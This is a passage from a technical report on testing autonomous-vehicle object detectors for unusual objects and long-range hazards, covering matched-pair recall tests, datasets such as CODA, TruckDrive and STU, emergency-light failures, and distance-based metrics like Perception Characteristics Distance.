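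ExceptionDrive tests planners, but its pairs of original and edited images can also test a camera detector. A tester should count the hazard as found only if the detector draws a box at its location in the edited image and not in the original. The tester should also insert ordinary cars with the same editor. If the detector finds a smaller share of these than of real cars at the same distance, flaws in the editing may also explain some of the missed hazards.

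The pairs are unsuitable for detectors that also use lidar, because only the images change. They probably also favour easy hazards, since the automated review scored visibility and barely visible hazards would score poorly.

### Generating whole scenes

A simulator gives exact control of an object's distance and position. Bogdoll and colleagues turn structured descriptions of corner cases into scenes that run in the open simulator CARLA. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model converts a text prompt into a scene for NVIDIA's simulator, which then renders many variations. However, a detector may not respond to rendered images as it does to real ones.

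Learned world models are trained on real recordings and generate sensor data directly. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents one, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces camera and lidar data. Its examples include an elephant, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. Engineers can change the vehicle's driving, the scene layout, the weather, or the time of day, and can convert ordinary dashcam video into data for Waymo's sensors. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the results match real sensor data.

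Any such conversion has to generate whatever the original camera did not record. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which turns front-camera clips into views from all around the vehicle, reports that fine texture is harder to recover in the rear views for this reason. A tester should therefore score only the parts of the scene that the original camera recorded.

Cheng and colleagues did test the generator that produced the tree-hauling trucks. A vision-language model recognized the requested type of object in 90.6% of generated image crops, compared with 95.4% of real ones. However, they kept only crops whose shorter side exceeded 100 pixels. With their 60-degree camera, an object 2.5 m across appears that large only within about 22 m. At 92 m it is 24 pixels across, so the result doesn't cover the distances at which a fast car must detect it. They also found that a standard technique for steering the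 generator systematically shifted lidar distances, so they had to replace it.

Generating a clip takes less time than staging the scene on a test track. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), whose examples include tigers and horses on the road, reports 0.19 s per frame for one camera, or about two minutes for a one-minute clip at ten frames a second. Cheng and colleagues' generator would take about 14 minutes on eight data-centre processors to produce a clip of the same length at full resolution for six cameras and a lidar.

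Before relying on generated clips, a tester should use the generator to recreate recorded approaches to ordinary trucks and compare the detector's recall on the real and generated versions in each distance bin. If the detector finds the real truck at 150 m but not the generated one, or the reverse, the generator is unsuitable for tests at that distance. The detector must not have been trained on the generator's output, because it could have learned to recognize the generator's flaws instead of the object.

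## Measuring how often unusual vehicles and objects are missed

If a detector misses 18 of 40 overturned trucks at 100 m in the rain, comparing that miss rate with the rate for upright trucks recorded under the same conditions shows how much the pose contributes to the misses.

### Comparing like with like

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Pair each unusual object with an ordinary one of similar size, at the same distance, in the same image zone, in the same light and equally visible.
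2. Run the detector on both, with the confidence threshold that the vehicle uses on the road.
3. Work out the class-agnostic recall, counting an object as found if a box covers it.
4. Among the unusual objects found, count how many have the right label.
5. Report each kind of object separately, with the number of pairs.

Some unusual objects have no exact counterpart. For a loose tyre, for example, a traffic cone is a reasonable match if the detector has learned to detect cones. The tester should take only one frame per encounter in each distance bin, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

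The table shows invented results for four kinds of object, all about 100 m away.

| Unusual object | Ordinary match | Pairs | Ordinary found | Unusual found | Unusual found with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on its side | Upright truck | 40 | 38 | 22 | 4 |
| Loose tyre | Traffic cone | 40 | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| Tanker with a mirror finish | Painted tanker | 40 | 38 | 32 | 30 |
| Pickup towed backwards | Pickup driving forwards | 40 | 39 | 38 | 36 |

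The detector found 104 of the 160 unusual objects, or 65%. Detection rates ranged from 30% for tyres to 95% for towed pickups, so adding more towed pickups to the test would raise the overall rate.

Comparing results within each pair gives more information than the totals. Suppose the detector found both trucks in 21 pairs, only the upright truck in 17, only the overturned truck in 1, and neither in 1. The 17-to-1 split is strong evidence that the pose matters. The detector probably missed both trucks in one pair because of the distance or the light.

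The labels affect how the vehicle responds. If the detector labeled 18 of the overturned trucks "unknown", the vehicle may still stop for them, but if it labeled them "pedestrian", the prediction stage may predict that they will move out of the lane as a pedestrian would.

### CODA and the 12.8% figure

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known measurement of missed unusual objects, though it did not use matched pairs. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with 5,937 unusual objects in 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs and concrete blocks. Each object had to block a possible path of the vehicle, or be about to, and had to be either outside the common classes or an odd example of one of them. The best standard detector reached a mean average recall of 12.8%.

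Most of the scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of a million scenes. The researchers removed the lidar points at ground level, grouped the rest into candidate objects and projected these onto the camera image. They discarded candidates that looked like background, and then any that a detector of common classes had found. People checked what remained. People also selected the scenes from the two smaller sources, KITTI and nuScenes.

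Like COCO's AP, the score averages over ten IoU thresholds, so it penalizes boxes that fit loosely. At a threshold of 0.5 alone, the same detector found 23.2% of the unusual objects, which means it missed about 77% rather than 87%. On the KITTI scenes, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the recall of another detector, Faster R-CNN, from 8.3% to 28.8% for large objects. A loose box marks an object's edges poorly, but it can still make a vehicle slow down, so testers should report recall at both 0.5 and 0.3.

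The selection also made the test harder, because the ONCE scenes favour objects that one detector had already missed. The 12.8% fell to 10.2% on those scenes alone. Over 90% of the objects fall outside the common classes, so most of the detectors had learned to treat many of them as background. Most of the objects are traffic equipment such as cones and barriers, so overturned trucks have little effect on the average.

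Comparing ordinary and odd examples of familiar classes is more informative. The detector that scored 12.8% had a recall of 40.4% on images from its own dataset and 27.5% on CODA's unusual pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, though part of this drop is still due to different cameras and cities.

CODA also cannot measure false alarms, because its annotators did not label every object. This favours detectors that draw many boxes. One version of RetinaNet drew an average of 86 boxes per image and scored 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and scored 8.3%. When the researchers allowed only ten boxes per image, the two scored almost the same.

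### Open-vocabulary detectors and language models

CODA's detectors had fixed lists of classes. An open-vocabulary detector instead takes a written description of what to look for, such as "object on the street", and is trained on large collections of captioned images. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tests several of these detectors on LostAndFound, a dataset of toys, boxes and other small objects on roads. The table gives some of the results on 179 images, each with one labelled object.

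| Detector | Description given | Objects found | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | "object" | 86% | 10.5 |
| Grounding DINO | "object on the street" | 91% | 11.4 |
| Grounding DINO | "something on the street" | 56% | 13.4 |
| YOLO-World | "object on the street" | 74% | 1.1 |
| YOLO-World | "obstacle on the street" | 5% | Almost none |
| Faster R-CNN | None, fixed classes | 21% | 3.8 |

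Open-vocabulary detectors can find many objects that an older detector misses. However, changing "object" to "obstacle" in the prompt cut YOLO-World's recall from 74% to 5%, so testers must set the prompt before the test and use the same wording as the vehicle. The false-alarm counts are probably too high, because some images contain unlabeled objects.

The test also covers only objects of at least 3,000 pixels, about 55 by 55. In images from TruckDrive's long-range truck camera, a tyre 60 cm across is that large only within 42 m. The results therefore don't show whether these detectors would find the tyre at 92 m, the distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h needs to detect it.

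Scores are much lower when the detector must also name the object. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels 6,597 unusual objects in 2,000 scenes from five driving datasets. It counts a detection only if the box fits and the label is close in meaning to the right one. In the nuScenes scenes, YOLO-World had a recall of 10.2% on categories absent from the nuScenes training set and 18.7% on the others. Co-DETR, a detector with fixed classes, scored 0% and 45.4%. It scored zero on the absent categories because it cannot output labels for them. Class-agnostic scoring would give it credit for any such object that it boxed.

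CODA-LM, a successor to CODA for vision-language models, adds written descriptions to about 10,000 images. In one of its tasks, described in *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025), the model receives a box around an unusual object and must explain what the object is and why it matters. A second language model grades the answer. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) lists an average score of 77.7 for a model fine-tuned on CODA-LM, with 86.2 for cones, 78.7 for barriers and 64.9 for signs. Barriers are rarer than signs in the dataset but score higher, so rarity alone does not explain the differences. These scores do not measure whether the model would have noticed the object without the box.

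*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 video models on 1,709 dashcam clips of collisions and other hazards, using 16 frames from each clip. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, correctly explained 46.5% of the events when asked whether anything was unusual or dangerous and why, but only 31.2% when asked simply to describe the clip.

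GPT-5 also answered "yes, something is wrong" for 97.8% of the clips, but every clip contained a hazard, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Because the clips show whole events rather than single objects, the results cannot replace a measurement of object detection. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.

### What lidar adds

Lidar measures shape directly, so it might find objects that cameras miss. CODA offers some evidence for this. It tested its own lidar-and-camera method for finding unusual objects as a detector on hand-selected KITTI scenes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the method found 44.9% of large objects, compared with 8.3% for Faster R-CNN using the camera alone.

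Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of lidar in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. They placed buckets, chairs, ladders and other objects on quiet roads and drove past at up to 50 km/h with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. Their dataset has 70 recordings with such objects, including two where the objects were already lying on public roads. Annotators marked the lidar points of each "anomaly", meaning a potentially dangerous object absent from the training data.

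The researchers tested five ways of giving each lidar point an anomaly score, all built on a network that assigns every point to a known class. The simplest, Max Logit, gives a high score to points that fit none of the known classes well. A deep ensemble combines three separately trained networks and uses their disagreements. Counting only matches with an IoU above 0.5, Max Logit found 26.1% of the objects and the ensemble found 16.8%.

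The published scores also reveal the number of false alarms, because they include:

recognition quality = found ÷ (found + ½ × false alarms + ½ × missed)

The ensemble's recognition quality was 10.4%. It found 16.75 of every 100 real objects and missed 83.25, which works out at about 200 false alarms per 100 real objects. Max Logit's recognition quality was 2.1%, which works out at about 2,300. A vehicle could not brake for all of these. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) shows that some of the false alarms arise because the ensemble gives many ordinary points on roads and buildings a high anomaly score.

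Performance also fell steeply with distance. The table gives the AP for individual lidar points.

| Distance | Deep ensemble | Max Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 7.63% | 2.25% |
| 10–20 m | 8.49% | 1.53% |
| 20–30 m | 3.42% | 1.20% |
| 30–40 m | 0.38% | 0.27% |
| 40–50 m | 0.03% | 0.01% |

Random scores would give an AP roughly equal to the share of anomalous points, which is below 0.1% over the whole dataset. The methods may therefore do no better than chance at 40 to 50 m. The dataset has labels out to 150 m, but the researchers scored only the first 50 m because much of the training data has no labels beyond that. They also left out objects with fewer than five lidar points.

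These numbers probably understate how useful lidar is to a vehicle that only needs to stop. In one example, the network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high confidence. This counts as a failure in anomaly detection, but a planner would still receive an obstacle in the right place. Measuring how well lidar detects obstacles requires scoring the same recordings without regard to class.

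Nekrasov and colleagues also tested camera methods on the front view. These reached an average precision of 27% to 37%, compared with 7% for the lidar ensemble, which was tested in all directions. But to catch 95% of the anomalous points, the best camera method would have to flag 62% of normal points, while the lidar ensemble would have to flag 37%. The camera methods seem better at detecting the clearest anomalies and worse at detecting the hardest ones, though this comparison is rough because the fields of view differ.

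Adding lidar to a camera detector can also raise its score without detecting any new objects. In OpenAD's 3D test, Xia and colleagues' method first finds objects in the image with YOLO-World and then estimates their distance. With the camera alone, its recall on unseen categories was 7.2% in the nuScenes scenes and 3.5% in the others. When it also used lidar to estimate distance, recall rose to 12.7% and 14.2%. YOLO-World still found every object from the camera image, so the gain came from placing the boxes more accurately.

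Lidar is most likely to help with solid objects that are fairly close and rise clearly above the road surface. Xia and colleagues note that lidar alone cannot detect cables or nails near the road surface. Nekrasov and colleagues found that a common program for removing ground points worked well at short range, but farther away it often produced false objects or removed real ones. A tester should run the matched comparison for each sensor separately, then for the combined system, and list the objects that every sensor missed.

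### Flashing emergency lights

An ordinary car can become hard to detect when only the light changes. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *PaniCar* after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. Their experiment is a nearly perfect matched comparison because the car, camera and position stay the same.

Researchers fitted emergency lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with the lights off and 15 with them on. They ran four widely used detectors on every frame. With the lights off, the confidence scores stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores of three detectors, YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD, fluctuated, dropping below 0.4. In one frame SSD's score was 0.03, below every threshold Autoware uses.

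In a separate recording, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate at which the lights flashed, so the misses fall in consecutive frames. If a score is below the threshold for half of each flash cycle, the detector loses the car for about 0.4 s at a time, long enough for a vehicle at 100 km/h to travel 11 m. Three standard trackers did not make up for the lost detections.

Darkness and slower shutter speeds made the effect worse. The colour of the lights made little difference, but results varied between light sets. Faster R-CNN scored below 0.4 in 20% of frames with one red and blue set, but stayed above 0.9 in 90% of frames with a blue set. A tester should therefore use several light sets and patterns, at night. Feldman and colleagues tested distances from 3 to 30 m, far short of the 92 m required at 100 km/h, and found the highest average scores at 10 m.

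The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, runs two detectors side by side. One is the original, working on the original image. The other is a copy trained further on night images with artificial emergency lights, and it receives an image from which another network has removed the glare. Caracetamol then combines their detections. The researchers tested the added branch on real videos of emergency vehicles from YouTube:

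| Detector | Average confidence | Lowest confidence | Share above 0.5 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.59 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.21 → 0.45 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

Removing the glare added about 5 ms per frame on a desktop graphics processor. For Faster R-CNN, most of the improvement came from the extra training, which raised the average to 0.80 on its own and added no time per frame. At a threshold of 0.5, the new YOLOv3 branch finds every car, but at 0.8 it finds fewer than the original detector.

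The results cover only confidence in real cars. Further training could also raise a detector's confidence in things that are not cars, so a tester should measure false alarms at night before accepting it as a remedy. The study used Tesla's camera but not Tesla's detector, so the weakness it found may have contributed to the crashes but does not establish why they happened.

### Familiar objects in strange poses and places

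In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rendered 3D models of familiar objects, including vehicles, at many angles. Image classifiers recognized the objects in their usual poses but misclassified 97% of possible poses. About three quarters of the poses that misled one classifier also misled YOLOv3, an object detector. The 97% is a poor estimate for driving because it includes poses such as a bus seen from directly below. Still, the result shows that a model that recognizes upright trucks may not recognize one on its side.

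Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, copied objects from one part of an image and pasted them elsewhere. When they moved a pasted object, a detector could lose it or change its label, and could also change its detections of other objects. A tester who edits a tyre into a scene should therefore also check whether the detector still finds the cars around it.

Mütze and colleagues replaced the objects in the LostAndFound dataset with generated ones, often bizarre mixtures of several things, and kept the rest of each scene. Some scenes produced misses almost every time, whatever the object, while most produced none. They conclude that location matters more than the kind of object. However, each new object filled roughly the same outline as the one it replaced, so "location" also includes size, distance and background.

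The generated objects were not a reliable substitute for real ones either. Grounding DINO, given the description "object", missed similar shares of real and generated objects (14% and 16%), but Faster R-CNN missed 79% of the real objects and only 38% of the generated ones.

A tester can isolate the effect of pose by placing a simulated truck at a fixed distance and tipping it from upright to flat on its side in 15-degree steps. If recall drops sharply at some angle, the tester can stage a real truck near that angle to check whether the drop also occurs outside the simulator. Moving the simulated truck from the roadside into the lane, while keeping its size in the image the same, isolates the effect of setting.

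### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Some images cause a detector to report objects that don't exist. *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types of Sensors*, in MIT Technology Review, describes a van with pictures of cyclists on its back that image-recognition software mistook for real cyclists. The simulation company Cognata, which found the problem, recommends combining sensors because each has different blind spots.

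In this case the wrong label causes the problem. A planner given only the presence of a solid object ahead would keep its distance from the van. If the van is labeled as cyclists, the planner may also slow down because it predicts that one of them will swerve.

This is part of the case for class-agnostic obstacle detection. The stronger argument is that no list of classes can include every object that might fall off a truck. A vehicle needs to locate a loose mattress and estimate its size, but it usually doesn't need to identify it as a mattress. Class labels still help predict how objects will move, so the obstacle detector should work alongside the ordinary one.

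Bunel and colleagues modified Faster R-CNN to report unknown objects, which raised its recall of them in CODA from 4% to 10% but also produced more false alarms. In simulated scenes with complete labels, only 16% of its unknown-object boxes were correct. Their check for drivable ground raised this to 21%, but the detector still missed about 90% of unknown objects in the simulator.

The further simulator training needed to learn the road check also reduced accuracy on everyday images. mAP on COCO was 0.24 after this training, compared with 0.43 for the original Faster R-CNN. Xia and colleagues avoided this loss by merging the results of two unchanged detectors, Co-DETR and YOLO-World. Adding YOLO-World to Co-DETR raised recall in the nuScenes scenes from 0% to 10.1% on unseen categories and from 45.4% to 46.7% on familiar ones.

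Whether a false alarm causes false braking depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a false box appears in the vehicle's lane in 1% of frames, at random, and the tracker needs three detections in a row at ten frames a second. Three false detections in a row would occur about once every 28 hours of driving. If the false box appears in 5% of frames, they would occur about every 14 minutes. In real driving they occur more often than this, because whatever causes a false alarm, such as a shadow or a patch of new asphalt, is usually still there in the next frame.

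Developers can limit the harm from false alarms by ignoring obstacles outside the planned path, requiring two sensors to agree, or slowing gently until the obstacle is confirmed. Each method can also delay or prevent the response to a real object. For instance, requiring camera and lidar to agree removes false alarms from shadows, but it also makes the system ignore a plank that only the camera detects.

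A tester can measure how much false braking the remedy causes by driving for many hours on ordinary roads and counting each false obstacle that would have made the vehicle brake. To judge whether the remedy is worth having, the tester should adjust the confidence thresholds until false braking is equally frequent with and without it, say once in 100 hours, and then compare how many overturned trucks and loose tyres each version finds.

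## Measuring how detection declines with distance

Most published miss rates for unusual objects were measured at short range. Nekrasov and colleagues, for example, scored lidar detection only out to 50 m, but a car at 100 km/h must detect lost cargo at 92 m, and a loaded truck on a wet road must detect it at 199 m. Testers need to measure how much detection worsens beyond 50 m, and whether it worsens faster for an overturned truck than for an upright one.

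### Pixels and lidar returns

*Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives a focal length of 1,682 pixels for the cameras of Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset with labels at long range. By the pinhole relation, a car 1.5 m high then appears about 17 pixels high at 150 m, and a piece of debris 0.3 m high appears about 5 pixels high at 100 m.

The number of lidar returns falls with the square of the distance, because the object covers fewer columns and also fewer rows of the scan:

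returns = width × height ÷ (distance² × column spacing × row spacing)

The spacings are angles in radians. *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data* (Herzog and Dietmayer, 2019) used a lidar that records 1,808 columns per revolution, or one every 0.2 degrees, with rows a third of a degree apart near the horizon. The table applies these spacings to the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and to debris 0.5 m wide.

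| Distance | Car, pixels high | Debris, pixels high | Car, lidar returns | Debris, lidar returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 50 | 10 | 53 | 3.0 |
| 100 m | 25 | 5 | 13 | 0.7 |
| 150 m | 17 | 3 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 200 m | 13 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 |

At 100 m the debris averages less than one return per sweep, so some sweeps miss it. Waymo's public dataset puts objects with five or fewer returns into its harder category, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fully Sparse Fusion for 3D Object Detection*. With this lidar, the car would enter that category at about 163 m and the debris at 39 m. Real counts can be lower because the reflected light also weakens with the square of the distance, and a dark surface may reflect too little to register.

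Combining lidar sweeps helps with stationary objects by putting more returns on them. *An Empirical Analysis of Range for 3D Object Detection* (Peri, Li and colleagues, 2023) merges five sweeps, which would give the debris about four returns at 100 m.

Geometry explains only part of the decline. Herzog and Dietmayer's detector found a reference car in 97.0% of frames within 20 m, 80.9% at 20 to 40 m and only 25.3% beyond 40 m. The formula gives about 66 returns from the rear of a car at 45 m, which ought to be enough to detect it. Herzog and Dietmayer point to the small patches that distant cars form in the scan and to the shortage of distant labelled cars in the training data. More training examples might fix the second problem without a better sensor.

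### Downsampling and coarse grids

Detectors rarely use everything the sensors record. Ewen and colleagues report a focal length of 3,304 pixels for the cameras in the TruckDrive highway dataset, somewhat less than the 3,880 that the nominal field of view implies. At that focal length, the debris at 100 m is 10 pixels high. However, Ghilotti and colleagues report that camera models had to shrink the images by a factor of three because of computing limits, which leaves the debris about 3 pixels high. Many detectors then divide the image into square patches. In the encoder that Ewen and colleagues chose, each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the debris fills only a small part of one.

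Detectors that use lidar commonly sort the points into a grid seen from above. If the cells stay the same size, doubling the range quadruples the number of cells. A grid covering Argoverse 2's 400 by 400 m area takes 16 times as much memory as one covering the 100 by 100 m area of nuScenes, and Li, Fan and colleagues could not fit two leading detectors of this type on their processors.

The alternative is to use larger cells. To run an end-to-end planner over an area 250 m square, Ghilotti and colleagues used a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each 1.25 m wide. The cell containing the debris then also contains more than a square metre of road.

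Larger cells also hurt detection close to the vehicle. Peri and colleagues trained the same lidar detector for different ranges on Argoverse 2 and measured its composite detection score, which is AP reduced for errors in position, size and heading. Within 50 m, a version trained to 50 m with 12.5 cm cells scored 31.5, while one trained to 150 m with 50 cm cells scored 16.9. A tester should therefore repeat the short-range tests whenever a developer extends a detector's range.

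Running separate models for near and far objects avoids this trade-off but takes almost three times as long. To save a third of that time, Peri and colleagues ran the far models only at every other step and, in between, moved the earlier detections forward by up to 0.5 s at constant velocity. An object that has just come into range has no earlier detection to move, so the system can miss it until the far models run again. A truck at 105 km/h could travel another 15 m in that time, so the tester should add this wait of up to 0.5 s to the system delay.

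### TruckDrive results by distance

Ghilotti and colleagues trained several existing detectors on TruckDrive and reported mAP for each distance bin. The table shows six of the detectors. The first three draw 2D boxes on the image, while the others must place a 3D box on the road.

| Detector | Sensors | Box | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Camera | 2D | 63.9% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 15.3% |
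| ViTDet | Camera | 2D | 58.3% | 51.8% | 33.9% | 3.3% |
| YOLO11x | Camera | 2D | 36.3% | 29.4% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| Far3D | Camera | 3D | 35.5% | 11.1% | 0.33% | Not reported |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 3D | 30.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% | Not reported |
| BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | 3D | 32.3% | 22.8% | 22.7% | Not reported |

Far3D's score falls sharply at long range because a camera doesn't measure distance. A 10% error in estimated distance is 2 m at 20 m but 20 m at 200 m, which puts the box in the wrong place even when the detector has recognized the vehicle. DINO avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate distance, so its 43.2% score doesn't mean that a planner could locate the object. Lidar measures distance directly, which probably explains why BEVFusion's score barely drops between the two farther bins. BEVFusion scores low at every distance, which Ghilotti and colleagues attribute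 to the coarse grid.

The 2D detectors also decline at very different rates. At 150 to 250 m, DINO keeps about two thirds of its short-range score, while YOLO11x keeps less than a quarter. A detector's long-range performance can't be inferred from its short-range score or from another detector's results.

DINO's mAP of 43.2% is an average over ten IoU thresholds, so it depends on how well the boxes fit and is not the share of objects found. Small boxes are harder to fit. If a box is two pixels too far right and two pixels too low, the IoU with the Argoverse 2 camera is 0.94 for the rear of a car at 20 m, 0.66 for the same car at 150 m and 0.30 for the debris at 100 m. At a threshold of 0.5, the debris would count as missed. Part of the decline in mAP therefore reflects less accurate boxes rather than missed objects. Reporting recall at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 in each bin helps to separate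 the two.

### What Telescope improves

Telescope, which also comes from Torc Robotics and Princeton, enlarges distant objects before the image is reduced in size. An encoder first processes a small copy of the image, and a small network uses the result to estimate the centre and radius of the region where the distant objects are. The program then warps the full-resolution image around that centre, shrinks it to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and runs the detector. A point at distance r from the centre moves to:

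new distance = (1 − w) × r + w × tanh(2r), where w = (1 − r ÷ R)²

R is the radius of the region, and image coordinates run from −1 to 1. Near the centre, w is close to 1 and tanh(2r) is close to 2r, so objects there double in height and width, roughly as they would at half the distance from the camera. Points beyond R do not move, and the ring just inside R shrinks to make room for the enlarged centre.

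The table gives mAP on TruckDrive as the researchers added each part. RFLA was the best of the earlier detectors beyond 250 m.

| Detector | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Beyond 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA | 50.1% | 32.0% | 23.9% | 18.5% |
| SAM3 encoder with a standard detection stage | 52.3% | 34.4% | 24.4% | 17.1% |
| With de-noising added | 69.2% | 48.3% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| With enlargement added (Telescope) | 60.8% | 50.7% | 33.5% | 32.6% |

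Beyond 250 m, Telescope raises the best earlier score from 18.5% to 32.6%, a relative gain of 76%. Most of the gain comes from de-noising, a training method in which the detector learns to correct deliberately distorted boxes. Enlargement by image warping adds 3.4 points beyond 250 m but lowers the score by 8.4 points within 50 m. At the 114 to 199 m a loaded truck needs to stop, enlargement adds only one or two points, so a developer might reasonably adopt the training method without the enlargement.

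DINO scored 33.5% within 50 m in this study, compared with 63.9% in Ghilotti and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. Differences in image size or training may explain the gap. Comparisons between detectors are reliable only within one study.

The bins themselves need care too. Because lidar and radar are unreliable at the longest ranges, Ewen and colleagues estimated each object's distance from the height of its labelled box and the average height of its class:

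estimated distance = true distance × average height of the class ÷ real height of the object

The average height used for debris is 0.41 m, so a mattress standing on edge, 1.5 m high and 150 m away, would be put in the bin for objects within 50 m. A plank 0.1 m thick and 50 m away would appear to be 205 m away. The average height used for people is 0.70 m, which would put a standing adult 250 m away at about 100 m. The bins are reasonable for ordinary trucks, but a tester who wants to bin unusual objects needs measured distances, for example from satellite positioning on a test track or by working backward from later frames.

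### When the distant object is also unusual

The Argoverse 2 dataset is the natural place to look for results on rare objects at long range. *Argoverse 2* (2023) lists 26 evaluation classes, including strollers, wheelchairs and dogs, and *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that the official evaluation extends to 150 m.

The published scores show the effects of rarity and distance separately, so none of them gives the score for a truck cab at 120 m or for debris at 92 m. With all distances pooled, Li, Fan and colleagues' detector reached an AP of 70.8% for regular vehicles, 36.1% for school buses and 26.7% for truck cabs, and Telescope scored 65.1% for cars and 39.7% for debris on TruckDrive. Averaged over all classes, Peri and colleagues' 150 m model scored 16.9 at 0 to 50 m, 9.4 at 50 to 100 m and 5.3 at 100 to 150 m. Telescope's mAP on the same dataset, also averaged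 over classes, fell from 26.8% within 50 m to 10.4% at 50 to 150 m and 3.6% at 150 to 250 m.

Rarity and distance probably reinforce each other's effect on detection. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that on nuScenes, which has labels only out to 50 m, a lidar detector scored 76.4% mAP on the most common classes and 3.5% on the rarest. Using a camera detector to correct its labels raised the score on the rarest classes to 29.2%, and replacing the camera detector's output with perfect boxes raised it to 73.6%. The lidar detector had evidently located most of the rare objects but misclassified them. Objects farther away cover fewer pixels in the camera image, which leaves less information for correcting their labels.

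The same method discards any camera detection that has no match in the lidar detector's output. This is sensible at short range, where lidar detects nearly everything, but at 100 m the debris averages 0.7 lidar returns, so the method would often discard a correct detection.

*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed around this weakness. Its camera branch can propose objects that lidar missed, using one general-purpose image model to recognize them and another to estimate depth. The paper also comes closest to breaking down results by both distance and rarity. On a private highway dataset with many rare classes, it reports each class's improvement over a baseline at 0 to 50 m, 50 to 200 m and 200 to 230 m. These improvements do not show how many rare objects the detector still misses, and the 50 to 200 m bin covers nearly every distance that matters for stopping.

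A tester can measure the combined effect with four sets of approaches. In this invented example, each set has 60 encounters, with one frame taken from each:

| Truck | Found at 50 m | Found at 150 m |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 58 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| On its side | 45 of 60 | 18 of 60 |

Moving the upright truck from 50 m to 150 m cuts detections from 58 to 48, which is 83% of the short-range count. If distance had the same proportional effect on the overturned truck, the detector would find 45 × 0.83, or about 37, at 150 m, but it found only 18. Neither a short-range test of overturned trucks nor a long-range test of upright ones would have revealed the loss of the other 19. If the tester can use only one set of overturned trucks, it should be placed at the required distance.

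### Perception Characteristics Distance

Scores for bins do not directly answer the question of how far away a detector can be relied on. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a measure (PCD) that does. It takes a series of frames of one object at known distances and turns them into a single distance in five steps:

1. For each frame, multiply the IoU of the detector's box by its confidence score. A box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.56, and a miss scores zero.
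2. Fit a smooth curve through the scores to get the expected score at each distance, f(x). The researchers use a spline, a chain of short polynomial curves, with a penalty for sharp bends.
3. Look for distances at which the scatter around the curve changes. For each candidate, compare one variance for all the frames with separate variances for those on either side.
4. If splitting the frames improves the fit significantly, keep the split and repeat the search on each side. Each resulting segment has its own standard deviation, σ.
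5. Choose a score threshold, y, and a required probability, p. The PCD is the farthest distance at which the probability of a score above y is greater than p.

The comparison in the third step uses the number of frames before the candidate, a, and after it, b:

improvement = (a + b) × log(overall variance) − a × log(variance before) − b × log(variance after)

In the researchers' simulations, half the frames were on each side of the change, and the variance had to roughly triple before the method detected the change.

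If the scores in a segment follow a normal distribution, the condition in the last step becomes:

f(x) > y + z × σ

Here z is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. It is −0.52 for p = 0.3, 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9.

Suppose the fitted score of an upright truck is 0.9 − 0.004 × distance, and σ is 0.05 up to 80 m and 0.15 beyond. The tester sets y at 0.5. With p = 0.5, the fitted score must exceed 0.5, so the PCD is 100 m. With p = 0.9, the fitted score must exceed 0.5 + 1.28 × 0.05, or 0.56, up to 80 m, and it is still 0.58 at 80 m. Beyond 80 m it must exceed 0.69, which it never does, so the PCD is 80 m. With p = 0.3, the fitted score need only exceed 0.42 beyond 80 m, so the PCD is 120 m.

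The same detector thus has a PCD of 80, 100 or 120 m, depending on p. For a car that needs 92 m, it passes at p = 0.5 and fails at p = 0.9. At p = 0.5 the scatter drops out of the formula, so the PCD does not depend on how erratic the detector is. Below 0.5, more scatter makes the PCD longer. Jiang, Shi and colleagues suggest values of 0.1 to 0.3 for both thresholds in emergency braking for pedestrians, because they consider early detection more important than precision. A low y is defensible for that reason, but a low p allows a detector to pass even if it fails in most frames. For a safety test, p should be well above 0.5.

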